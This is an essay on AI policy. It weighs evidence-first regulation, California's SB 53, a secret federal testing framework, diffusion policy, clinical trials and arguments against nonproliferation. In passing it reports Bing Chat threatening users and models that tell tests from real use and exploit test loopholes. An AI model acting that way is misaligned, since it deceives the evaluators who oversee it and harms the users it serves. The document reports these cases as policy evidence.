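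Some of these recommendations soon became law. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the California Senate had passed SB 53 as a whistleblower bill in May. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, broadened it after the working group reported, and Newsom signed it in September. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June, and the governor signed it in December.

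SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a company that violates its framework. The law also protects employees who work on managing risks if they report a serious danger, even if no law has been broken. Developers must report certain incidents within 15 days. But the law doesn't require outside evaluation or include a safe harbor for outside researchers.

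California's law also covers only a few kinds of serious incident, such as deaths caused by a stolen model or by loss of control. It normally excludes ordinary fraud and break-ins that injure nobody. The state will therefore collect evidence about catastrophes but little of the evidence about everyday misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

### The case against waiting for proof

Months before either document appeared, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Among other works, it criticized a 2024 forerunner of the Science article, also written by Bommasani, Narayanan and others, which said that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy," the risks should meet a high standard of evidence.

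Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on the technical and management decisions that led to this behavior. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that if engineers describe design dangers in emails, an opposing lawyer could use those emails in court. A company that thoroughly investigates its own product may therefore create evidence against itself.

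Researchers outside the companies have biases too. They tend to study what they can easily measure, so they are more likely to find openly abusive statements about a group than subtle prejudice. A good safety record can also mislead them about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

Money may also influence the research. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or received funding from them. They also complain that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't list. The version in Science lists its authors' ties.

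Finally, delay helps whoever benefits from the current rules. Casper and colleagues compare the AI debate to earlier ones about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies spread doubt about the science and then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay."

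The critique is most convincing on companies' control of information, a point Bommasani and his colleagues largely accept. Both the California report and the Science article cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as warnings. But bias can also exaggerate danger. Anthropic promoted Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous, and Epoch AI later found the evidence for some of the model's abilities unclear. Safety researchers also have reason to publish their most alarming results.

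Tobacco is also an imperfect comparison because researchers had extensive data on smokers' deaths by the mid-1960s, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Ozone depletion is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had measured it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues don't think governments should ban things on weak evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the package is process regulation. Uncertainty about an ingredient may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label.

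They propose 15 process rules for AI. Developers would have to register frontier models, including unreleased ones, and report on risks, security, computing use and shutdown procedures. Other rules cover incident reports and whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures, so the two sides disagree less than the word "pitfalls" suggests. Supporters of evidence-first policy can fairly answer the charge of delay by saying that a reporting duty backed by fines is already regulation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, likewise recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers.

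Casper and colleagues are too optimistic about how easily process rules work, though. They consider the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks. But New York City's hiring audits showed that a process rule produces little evidence without inspectors and a clear definition of who must report.

The remaining dispute is about substantive restrictions. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone these, but not necessarily a decisive one. Narayanan and Kapoor come much closer to treating it as decisive, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

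### The evidence dilemma and the calendar

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma." A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report, which Kapoor helped write and Narayanan advised on, doesn't recommend specific policies.

More time may not bring better evidence. AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Reports can also fall behind AI's progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to issue an update between editions because yearly publication was too slow.

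A rough measure of how much can change while a government waits is the total number of months needed to notice a harm, pass a law and bring it into force, divided by the number of months between new frontier models. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over federal AI testing, puts the interval between releases at a few weeks or months. The table assumes three months.

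| Case | Notice | Legislate | Enforce | Total months | Model generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden incident, California's pace | 1.5 | 12 | 3 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Gradual harm, EU's pace | 24 | 39 | 40 | 103 | About 34 |
| Reporting rule and legal powers already in place | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | About 1 |

The first case allows six weeks for an investigation, about as long as OpenAI and outside evaluators took to publish detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack. The other figures come from SB 53. Newsom signed it a year after his veto, and it took effect three months later.

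The second case assumes that researchers need two years to establish a gradual harm. It adds the 39 months the EU took to bring the AI Act into force after proposing it, and the further 40 months before the delayed duties for uses such as hiring apply to companies. The last case uses California's 15-day reporting deadline and assumes that a regulator with existing powers needs three months to investigate and act.

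At California's pace, noticing the harm accounts for only a month and a half of the delay, so even instant detection would save just half a model generation. Reporting rules therefore do little to speed up the response unless someone already has the power to act on the reports.

These numbers don't measure danger, because five new models might add hardly any risk, or the first might add a great deal. Existing law also applies in the meantime.

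The pace of model releases also strengthens the argument for caution about legislating, because a law written with today's models in mind may take effect five or six models later. SB 53, for instance, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bommasani and colleagues had already observed that the computing needed for a given level of performance was decreasing, so capable models could fall below that threshold.

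They contrast AI with seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. At three months per generation, nine years would be 36 generations of AI models.

### Who has said how much evidence is enough

A government can shorten the delay by deciding in advance what it will do if a test gives a particular result. AI companies have published the clearest thresholds of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues describe how close three of these companies thought they were to their thresholds in the first half of 2025.

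| Company | Threshold | Company's own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons of mass destruction | Added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed |
| OpenAI | A model could meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats | Considered its models "on the cusp" |
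| Google | A model could cut the cost of serious cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more | Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level below the threshold |

By the end of the year, twelve companies had published or updated such frameworks. They are useful because they commit a company to an answer before it has a product to sell. But each company writes its own definitions, tests its own models and can revise the rules. Words like "significantly" and "meaningfully" leave a lot of room for judgment. The thresholds mostly trigger the company's own safeguards, and a government that wanted to restrict a model would still have to decide what evidence justified that.

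Anthropic added protection to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the danger was real, which reversed the burden of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor favor. They could answer that a company is free to be cautious with its own product, but a state needs a better justification to force caution on others. That answer is consistent, but it leaves open what justification would be enough.

The scholars who favor evidence-first policy have not said how much evidence is enough either. The Science article recommends if-then protocols without proposing one. The 2024 version called for a "blueprint" of responses to different conditions, which Casper and colleagues found too vague to use. The charge of delay is hard to answer without a stated threshold, because someone who never sets one can always ask for more evidence. Marchant and Stevens made the same complaint about supporters of precaution.

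A usable rule could be simple. In the earlier example, a legislature might require a developer to check customers' identities before giving them access to a model if it doubles the number of beginners who can plan a virus experiment, from 10 in 100 to 20. Opponents could dispute the threshold or the identity checks before anyone knew which company the rule would affect.

### The White House's unpublished framework

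In the summer of 2026, the US government set up a voluntary testing framework, ordered by President Trump in June, that lets federal officials examine frontier models before release. Constantin (2026) reported on August 3, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the benchmarks and the thresholds for coverage are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House wouldn't publish it. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

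OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. Open-source developers were largely excluded, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. It was still secret when CBS News reported on it on September 10.

In June 2026, the administration also stopped the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal unit that evaluates models, from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Science article had cited CAISI as a sign that the United States still supported evidence-based work. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing, noting in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the unit had publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones.

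There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a detailed test of weapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general findings about risk and hold back specific flaws until the companies responsible had time to fix them. These reasons can justify classified benchmarks, but they hardly justify withholding from the public which companies take part or how officials choose who gets early access.

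Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested that information in August and sued on September 1. It argues that independent evaluators working on the failures behind the Hugging Face attack can't tell whether the government tests for those failures. They might duplicate the government's work or miss a gap that officials already know about. Legislators can't learn from the results either, and a hospital regulator can't warn hospitals about a weakness nobody has disclosed to it.

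The two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that improve public information about AI, and a secret program does very little to improve it, even if its tests are excellent. Casper and colleagues proposed that companies give the authorities a full copy of their safety documents and give everyone else a redacted one. Congress could require the executive branch to follow the same rule.

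## Policies to speed useful adoption and reform institutions

Better evidence can speed the adoption of AI as well as restrain it, because a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs published test results as much as a regulator does. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do much more to help useful AI spread. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, summarizes the advice as "Promote diffusion, not innovation." On the normal-technology view, the benefits don't arrive automatically with better models, because a clinic or a tax office has to reorganize before it gains much, as factories did with electricity. Public policy can make that reorganization easier or harder.

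### Why some countries gain more from the same technology

The historical argument comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding asks why some countries overtook others during three industrial revolutions. Ding thinks most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come later, when many other industries adopt it, so a country needs a broad base of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to a mill or a bank. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that a country pulls ahead by inventing and dominating new industries.

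Ding compares the two explanations in three cases: Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to America in the late twentieth century. He finds that diffusion explains the cases better. Japan, for example, led the world in several electronics industries in the 1980s but never overtook the United States.

Ding (2023) applied the idea to China in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a US Senate committee. He sorted the indicators in a 2020 index of national innovation by whether they measure inventing technology or spreading it. China's average world rank was 13.8 for inventing, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading, compared with America's 26.9. Ding calls this gap a "diffusion deficit" and thinks the Soviet Union had one too, so analysts who looked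 mainly at its inventions overrated it.

Ding's three historical cases can't prove a general law, and his figures for China are old. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead of the United States in deploying AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. That contradicts Ding's ranking of the two countries but not his theory, since the paper and Ding both treat wide deployment as the source of power. Ding also limits his claim to long-run economic growth and says it applies less to military strength. A country that follows this advice could therefore still have good reason to care who builds the most capable model.

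### How much people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor based their original claim of slow adoption on a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming still run that survey and now put the share of adults in August 2024 at 45 percent. The table combines results from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the three economists, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

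| Americans aged 18 to 64 | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours that AI assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours that AI saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

In a 40-hour week, 2.2 percent is about 53 minutes, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. The workers estimate their own savings, and an hour saved isn't necessarily an hour of extra output.

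These figures fit the description of AI as widely but lightly used. They are much weaker evidence on whether diffusion will take decades. The share of assisted hours will reach half of all work in about 35 years if it keeps rising by the same amount each year, or in a little over eight if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Less than two years of data can't show which pattern the country is following.

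AI use is also limited within occupations. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them. Workers who handle sensitive records use AI much less than their tasks would suggest. For example, 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use it, compared with a predicted 61 percent.

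Counts of users are a poor guide to useful adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts American use at 31.3 percent of the working-age population, half the economists' figure, and ranks the country 21st in the world. Surveys also conflict on whether Americans use AI more than Europeans. China Books Review's *Resetting America's AI strategy* cites a Google survey in which 29 percent of Americans and 42 percent of Europeans had used AI in the past year. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026) reports that Bick and colleagues found the opposite among workers, with 43 percent of Americans and 32 percent of Europeans using it for their jobs. They also found that AI saved 2.3 percent of hours in the United States and 1.4 percent in Europe. So far they have found no clear effect on employment in either place.

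### Settling legal doubts

Legal uncertainty is an obstacle that a government can remove without spending much. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the ESIGN Act of 2000. Before the act, American companies had to worry that courts might not enforce contracts signed online. The act prohibited denying a contract legal effect solely because it was electronic. Congress excluded some documents, including wills and eviction notices, for which a mistake or a missed email could do serious harm.

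Their other example is small drones. Until 2016, an American business generally needed an individual exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly one. The agency then issued general rules that required a pilot to pass a test, keep the drone in sight and normally stay below 400 feet. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the clearer rules with a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. Drones were also getting cheaper and better at the time, so the rules probably explain only part of the rise.

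Narayanan and Kapoor cite the drone rules because the rules both restricted pilots and helped the industry. With clear rules about which flights are allowed, a surveyor can buy insurance for them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI needs similar clarity about liability.

Legal clarity will be harder to provide for AI. The ESIGn Act settled one question about one kind of document, and a single federal agency controlled the airspace. When an AI system gives a patient bad advice, the responsible party might be the hospital, the software vendor or the developer of the underlying model, and the answer can differ from state to state. Clear laws can also be harmful. A law that freed hospitals from all liability would speed up adoption by leaving injured patients to bear the cost.

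### Training, data and electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in complements of automation, things that become more valuable or necessary as machines do more of the work. Their examples are AI literacy, job training, digitized records, open government data and a more reliable power grid.

Private companies tend to spend too little on things such as worker training and digitizing public records because they can't keep the benefits to themselves. A firm that trains a worker may lose that worker to a competitor. A company that pays to digitize a county's old land records helps everyone who uses them later. Public funding makes sense in such cases even if AI companies are rich.

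Ding would fund community colleges and certificate programs so that training produces ordinary AI engineers and not only elite researchers. He also recommends "technology diffusion institutions," such as applied technology centers and field services that help small businesses use AI. A machine shop with 20 employees can't hire an engineer to find out whether AI would improve its scheduling, but an adviser who visits 50 such shops might know.

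The evidence for courses for ordinary workers is weaker. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) describes work by Bick and colleagues on the gap in AI use between American and European workers. Differences in age, education, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for about 55 percent of the gap. With employer encouragement to use AI added, these factors accounted for more than 95 percent in five of the six European countries. Encouragement and access to tools predicted use far better than formal AI training did.

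This is only a correlation, and employers may encourage AI mostly where it is already useful. Still, it suggests that even many government-funded courses could change little if managers don't give workers AI tools and the time to try them. Workers seem to learn mainly by practice, since those who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that better energy infrastructure would help companies train new models as well as run existing ones. A government that builds it to spread AI will therefore also speed up frontier development.

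### Publishers and workers who lose

AI's usefulness depends partly on people who have reason not to cooperate, such as news publishers, who are wary of letting chatbots use their articles. Narayanan and Kapoor regard many of the deals so far as exploitative, because a publisher has little power against a large AI company and can't bargain jointly with other publishers. They suggest mandatory negotiation supervised by a regulator. If publishers expected fair terms, more of them would license their work, and chatbots could draw on better information.

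An AI company might respond by dropping news altogether. Meta did this in Canada in 2023, when it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram instead of paying publishers under a new law. A company whose chatbot needs current reporting to answer questions is less likely to do this, but it could still easily drop small publishers.

Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, propose an alternative modeled on the societies that collect royalties for musicians. They argue that AI companies already have the data to set prices. A company's choice of how much of each kind of text to train on shows how it values the different sources, and its measurements of how much a model improves with more data indicate what the whole collection is worth. This method could plausibly divide money between, say, newspapers and computer code, but it is much less clear how it would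 price a single article.

Workers who fear for their jobs can also slow adoption by resisting it at work or voting for politicians who promise to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger safety nets, partly because these would reduce public anxiety, and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Compensation is also a matter of fairness, whether or not it speeds adoption. If a change benefits the public as a whole, it is unfair for the translators and illustrators who lose their income to bear the loss alone.

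### Government as a user of AI

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand local rules. Within months, journalists found it telling employers that they could take a share of workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal. Narayanan and Kapoor blame inadequate testing and use the case as a warning that governments lose people's trust when they adopt AI too quickly. They also think the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, has used AI in many dubious ways.

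People use chatbots even when the government doesn't offer one. Tax and welfare rules are so complicated that many people already take their questions to commercial chatbots, which are less accountable for a wrong answer than a public agency would be. Narayanan and Kapoor draw here on Nicholas Bagley, a law professor who thinks American agencies have a "procedure fetish." Agencies add hearings, reviews and paperwork to make their decisions legitimate, but Bagley argues that the public also judges an agency by whether it does its job, so incompetence can undermine that legitimacy.

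New York could have reviewed its chatbot without delaying it for long. City lawyers could have graded its answers to the few hundred most common questions before launch, which would have taken weeks, not years. A rule requiring the same long review for every AI project would have delayed a mail-sorting program as much as the chatbot.

India Stack, a set of public systems for identity and payments, is a larger example, though of digital government rather than AI. It gave hundreds of millions of people in India access to banking. Weyl and colleagues point out that failures of its fingerprint and eye-scan checks have also denied food rations and pensions to some of India's poorest people. Employing a clerk with the authority to override the machine would cost money, but this matters more to those people than the system's speed.

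### Drug trials

The research agenda of STABL, Narayanan and Kapoor's new organization, uses medicine as its worked example. Some people commonly argue that a superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but complain that the conversation usually ends there. They want to ask whether trials themselves could be faster.

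A drug takes more than a decade to reach the market, and regulators approve only 7.9 percent of the candidates that enter Phase I, the first stage of human testing, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). Suppose a drug needs five years of discovery and laboratory work, six years of trials and one year of review. If AI cut the first stage from five years to one, the total would fall from twelve years to eight, and if AI eliminated that stage entirely, trials and review would still take seven years.

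A better drug doesn't make the trial much quicker to run. As Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* explains, someone still has to recruit perhaps a thousand patients at ten hospitals, satisfy unclear regulations and ship vials that must stay cold. Biology also limits the speed, because a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years.

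AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work, which people who see trials as the bottleneck tend to overlook. At today's success rate, companies put about 13 candidates into trials for each approval. If AI doubled that rate, they would need only six or seven, and the same hospitals and patients could test twice as many successful drugs even if no trial got shorter.

So far there is little sign that AI has improved drug development. An essay in the Timmerman Report calls the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited," and notes that earlier advances such as genomics didn't obviously raise the drug industry's overall productivity either. Two drugs that Generate Biomedicines designed with AI's help had completed Phase I by 2025, according to the National Academies' *Building Access to Tomorrow's Medicines* (2025). Phase I mainly tests safety, so this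 doesn't show that the drugs work.

The possible changes to trials carry very different risks.

| Change | What it could save | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds eligible patients in health records and drafts routine documents | Time spent on recruitment and paperwork | Missed patients, privacy breaches, errors that staff have to catch |
| Regulators accept an early sign, such as a blood test, in place of survival | Years of waiting | The sign improves but the patients don't |
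| A computer model predicts how untreated patients would have fared | Part or all of the comparison group | A wrong prediction makes a useless drug look effective |
| Simulations replace some tests on animals or people | Whole studies | The simulation misses a side effect |

Changes of the first kind are the obvious place to start. DCRI's *AI in Clinical Development Think Tank Meeting Brief* (2026) reports that experts at a May 2026 meeting consistently rated operational uses of AI as low-risk. These uses change neither the outcomes that a trial measures nor the method for deciding whether the drug caused them. Companies had used such tools successfully, but not yet at scale. One difficulty is that the tools need shared data, which companies prefer to keep to themselves.

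Judging treatments by early signs can save far more time, but it has badly misled doctors. In the 1980s, many heart attack patients took drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often preceded sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of the drugs were dying more often than patients on a placebo. An AI system trained on the heartbeat data would have made the same mistake.

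Predicted comparison groups and simulations are harder to judge because they have little track record yet. A regulator could build one by asking companies to run the model alongside conventional trials for several years and publish how often the results agreed. This would save no time at first, but it would show for which diseases the model was good enough to replace some trial patients. The accuracy required could vary by disease, since a patient with an untreatable cancer might reasonably accept more uncertainty than a healthy person taking a pill to prevent heart disease.

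### China and the United Arab Emirates

China has the most ambitious adoption program. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers six fields, including science, industry and government. The plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent "penetration" by 2027, in a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The target rises to 90 percent by 2030, with near-universal use by 2035, according to MERICS's *China's next five-year bet*. In March 2026, the government promised to "advance and expand" the program (China Daily, 2026).

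The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration. A factory that installs an AI agent nobody uses might count the same as one that has rebuilt its production around AI. Local officials who have to meet the target will have an incentive to count both. It will therefore be hard to tell in 2027 whether the program worked, even if China announces that it did.

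In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, the highest rate in the world, up from 64.0 percent at the end of 2025 and 59.4 percent earlier that year. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* links the success of the leading countries to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use. The Emirates had also run an AI summer camp for seven years, and about 67 percent of people there trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*.

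Microsoft sells AI, and it counts users rather than hours of use. The United Arab Emirates is also small and rich and took many measures at once, so nobody can say which of these factors mattered. The country is good evidence that very wide use is possible within a few years. Wide use doesn't show whether its offices and hospitals work any better, which matters more on the normal-technology view.

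### Whether faster adoption undermines the program

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they expect change to be slow, which gives people time to find mistakes, retrain and pass laws. They write that concern about safety is a major reason for the delay in dangerous work. It seems odd to count on that delay and also ask governments to shorten it.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls regulation versus diffusion a "false tradeoff." Drone rules and the ESIGN Act support this, since both made people more willing to use a technology by making it safer to rely on. Kapoor and colleagues grant that delay can be useful, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

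Governments can shorten delays that teach nobody anything and protect those that show how well a tool works, if they can tell them apart. A clinic is no safer after spending two years wondering whether the law allows it to use an AI scribe, but if it spends six months comparing the scribe's notes with its doctors', it learns how often the scribe is wrong. The low use of AI by medical secretaries in the survey could reflect either kind of delay. A clear rule would help if they are unsure what privacy law permits, but encouraging them to use the software would do harm if they have noticed that it mixes up patients.

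The tension largely disappears for misuse, because slow adoption holds back defenders but not attackers. It remains for accidents, because a target like China's gives managers a reason to skip the small trials that Narayanan and Kapoor count on to expose faulty systems. Training, open data and clear liability rules make adoption easier without setting a deadline, so they fit the rest of the program much better.

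Slow adoption of AI gives the labor market time to adjust. Suppose AI eventually eliminates a million jobs in some occupation. If that takes 20 years, 50,000 jobs disappear each year, and retirements might account for most of them. If it takes five years, the number is 200,000 a year, and many of the people who lose their jobs will be in mid-career with mortgages. Better regulation of AI would do little for them. A government that succeeds in speeding up adoption will need the safety net sooner, and would do well to fund it before promoting faster adoption.

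## The case against nonproliferation and licensing

Most of the policies Kapoor and Narayanan propose would have governments do more, for example to train workers, fund defenses and collect evidence. On nonproliferation, they want governments to hold back. They accept that criminals and hostile states could misuse powerful AI, but argue that no government can keep it from such people for long, and that a serious attempt would require more and more control over companies and researchers.

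### Why enforcement would have to keep tightening

Nuclear weapons are the usual model for nonproliferation. Limiting their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. In their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even with this much effort, nonproliferation was enforceable only because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to avoid.

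Kapoor and Narayanan see no bottleneck in AI that would let governments stop it from spreading. The main techniques for building models are public knowledge, and a rival state can match the best models within months. Developers release open-weight models that aren't far behind, and almost anyone can pay to use the closed ones. A government that licensed only frontier models would therefore soon see the same abilities in models its licenses didn't cover. To keep those abilities from criminals, it would have to restrict open-weight models next, and then decide who may use closed models over the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan think it might end up controlling what AI research people can publish.

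Falling costs would drive this escalation. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can track the most advanced AI in the world by watching the few companies able to pay for it. Keeping everyone away from a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid, is much harder because the cost of reproducing an ability drops quickly once someone has achieved it.

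Suppose the first model with that ability costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost falls by two thirds each year. The cost would be about $37 million after three years and about $4 million after five. Inspectors who started with a handful of companies would then have to watch thousands of organizations. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, imagines a world in which building a bomb takes less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to scrutinize anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

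Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail everywhere at once, and a society that had counted on it would have few other defenses. Even a barrier with a 90 percent chance of holding each year has only about a 35 percent chance of holding for ten years.

Brittleness is a good reason to add other defenses, but not to give up restrictions. The escalation argument applies mainly to a government that wants to keep a capability out of reach permanently. A rule that delayed the release of certain open-weight models by six months and then expired wouldn't need increasingly strict enforcement. But officials would have to apply it again to each new generation of models, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. They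 fear a permanent expansion of the government's power over what people may build and publish.

### Thompson's essay and the marks of an extraordinary intervention

Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that could justify such power. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." A model trained to write programs may also turn out to be good at breaking into them, and its developer may discover this only after training it. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, such surprises could come faster than governments can pass laws, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals.

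Thompson thinks policy should depend on whether AI is a normal technology, and he concludes that it isn't. He can understand letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China if AI is normal, and banning dangerous AI products if it isn't.

Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson never specifies which restrictions he wants. They want anyone who favors extraordinary measures to state the limits in advance, including whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where AI researchers can move. They expect the demands to grow as AI improves if no limit is stated.

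They define their own term, "extraordinary," more carefully. An extraordinary measure has three marks: it acts before harm occurs, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They also consider whether a less restrictive measure would work. A measure can be extraordinary without having all of these marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

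A licensing law that Congress debated and passed would be less extraordinary by this definition than a presidential order with the same content. Drug licensing also applies before any harm occurs and burdens honest companies, and few people regard it as an emergency measure. The definition is therefore a stronger objection to executive action than to licensing itself.

The reply to Thompson is also incomplete. It deals almost entirely with people misusing AI, but much of Thompson's concern is about AI that improves itself. Screening DNA orders and repairing hospital software would do little about that. His point about unexpected abilities, however, supports testing models before release more than banning them, because lawmakers can't ban an ability that nobody has noticed.

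### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with the US government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s. The government restricted exports of strong encryption software, arguing that the software would help criminals hide their communications. It also proposed that encryption products include a "backdoor" for the authorities, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of a well-known encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

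The export restrictions on encryption continued to cause harm after they ended. To sell abroad, American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products, and some software still supported it many years later. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make web browsers use it.

Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have generally worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Encryption is one precedent, but it fits some AI models much better than others. An encryption algorithm short enough to print on a T-shirt is impossible to contain. An open-weight model is much larger but nearly as hard to contain once it is on the internet. A closed frontier model stays on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can cut off every user in one evening.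 Encryption also mainly protects its users, while a model that can break into computers can directly harm others.

The other episode followed the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. That change put the burden back on wrongdoers, as Kapoor and Narayanan would favor.

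A similar rule for AI would cover hardly any developers, because a company that sells a general-purpose model seldom knows which customer is planning a crime. Bomb-making instructions also leave the reader to do the work, whereas a model can answer questions when something goes wrong and may be able to carry out an entire attack on software.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude only that a dangerous new technology shouldn't automatically lead to extraordinary measures. The precedents are strong enough to support that conclusion, though not all of them favor restraint. They note that terrorist attacks with dynamite led Americans to accept more surveillance by the federal government.

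### The June order and the Fable 5 suspension

A month after the reply to Thompson appeared, the Trump administration began trying several kinds of restriction. It had previously favored a hands-off approach, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that the president had recently backed away from an earlier order on AI safety. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the rejected May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The version President Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30.

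Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then let the government examine such a model before they give it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

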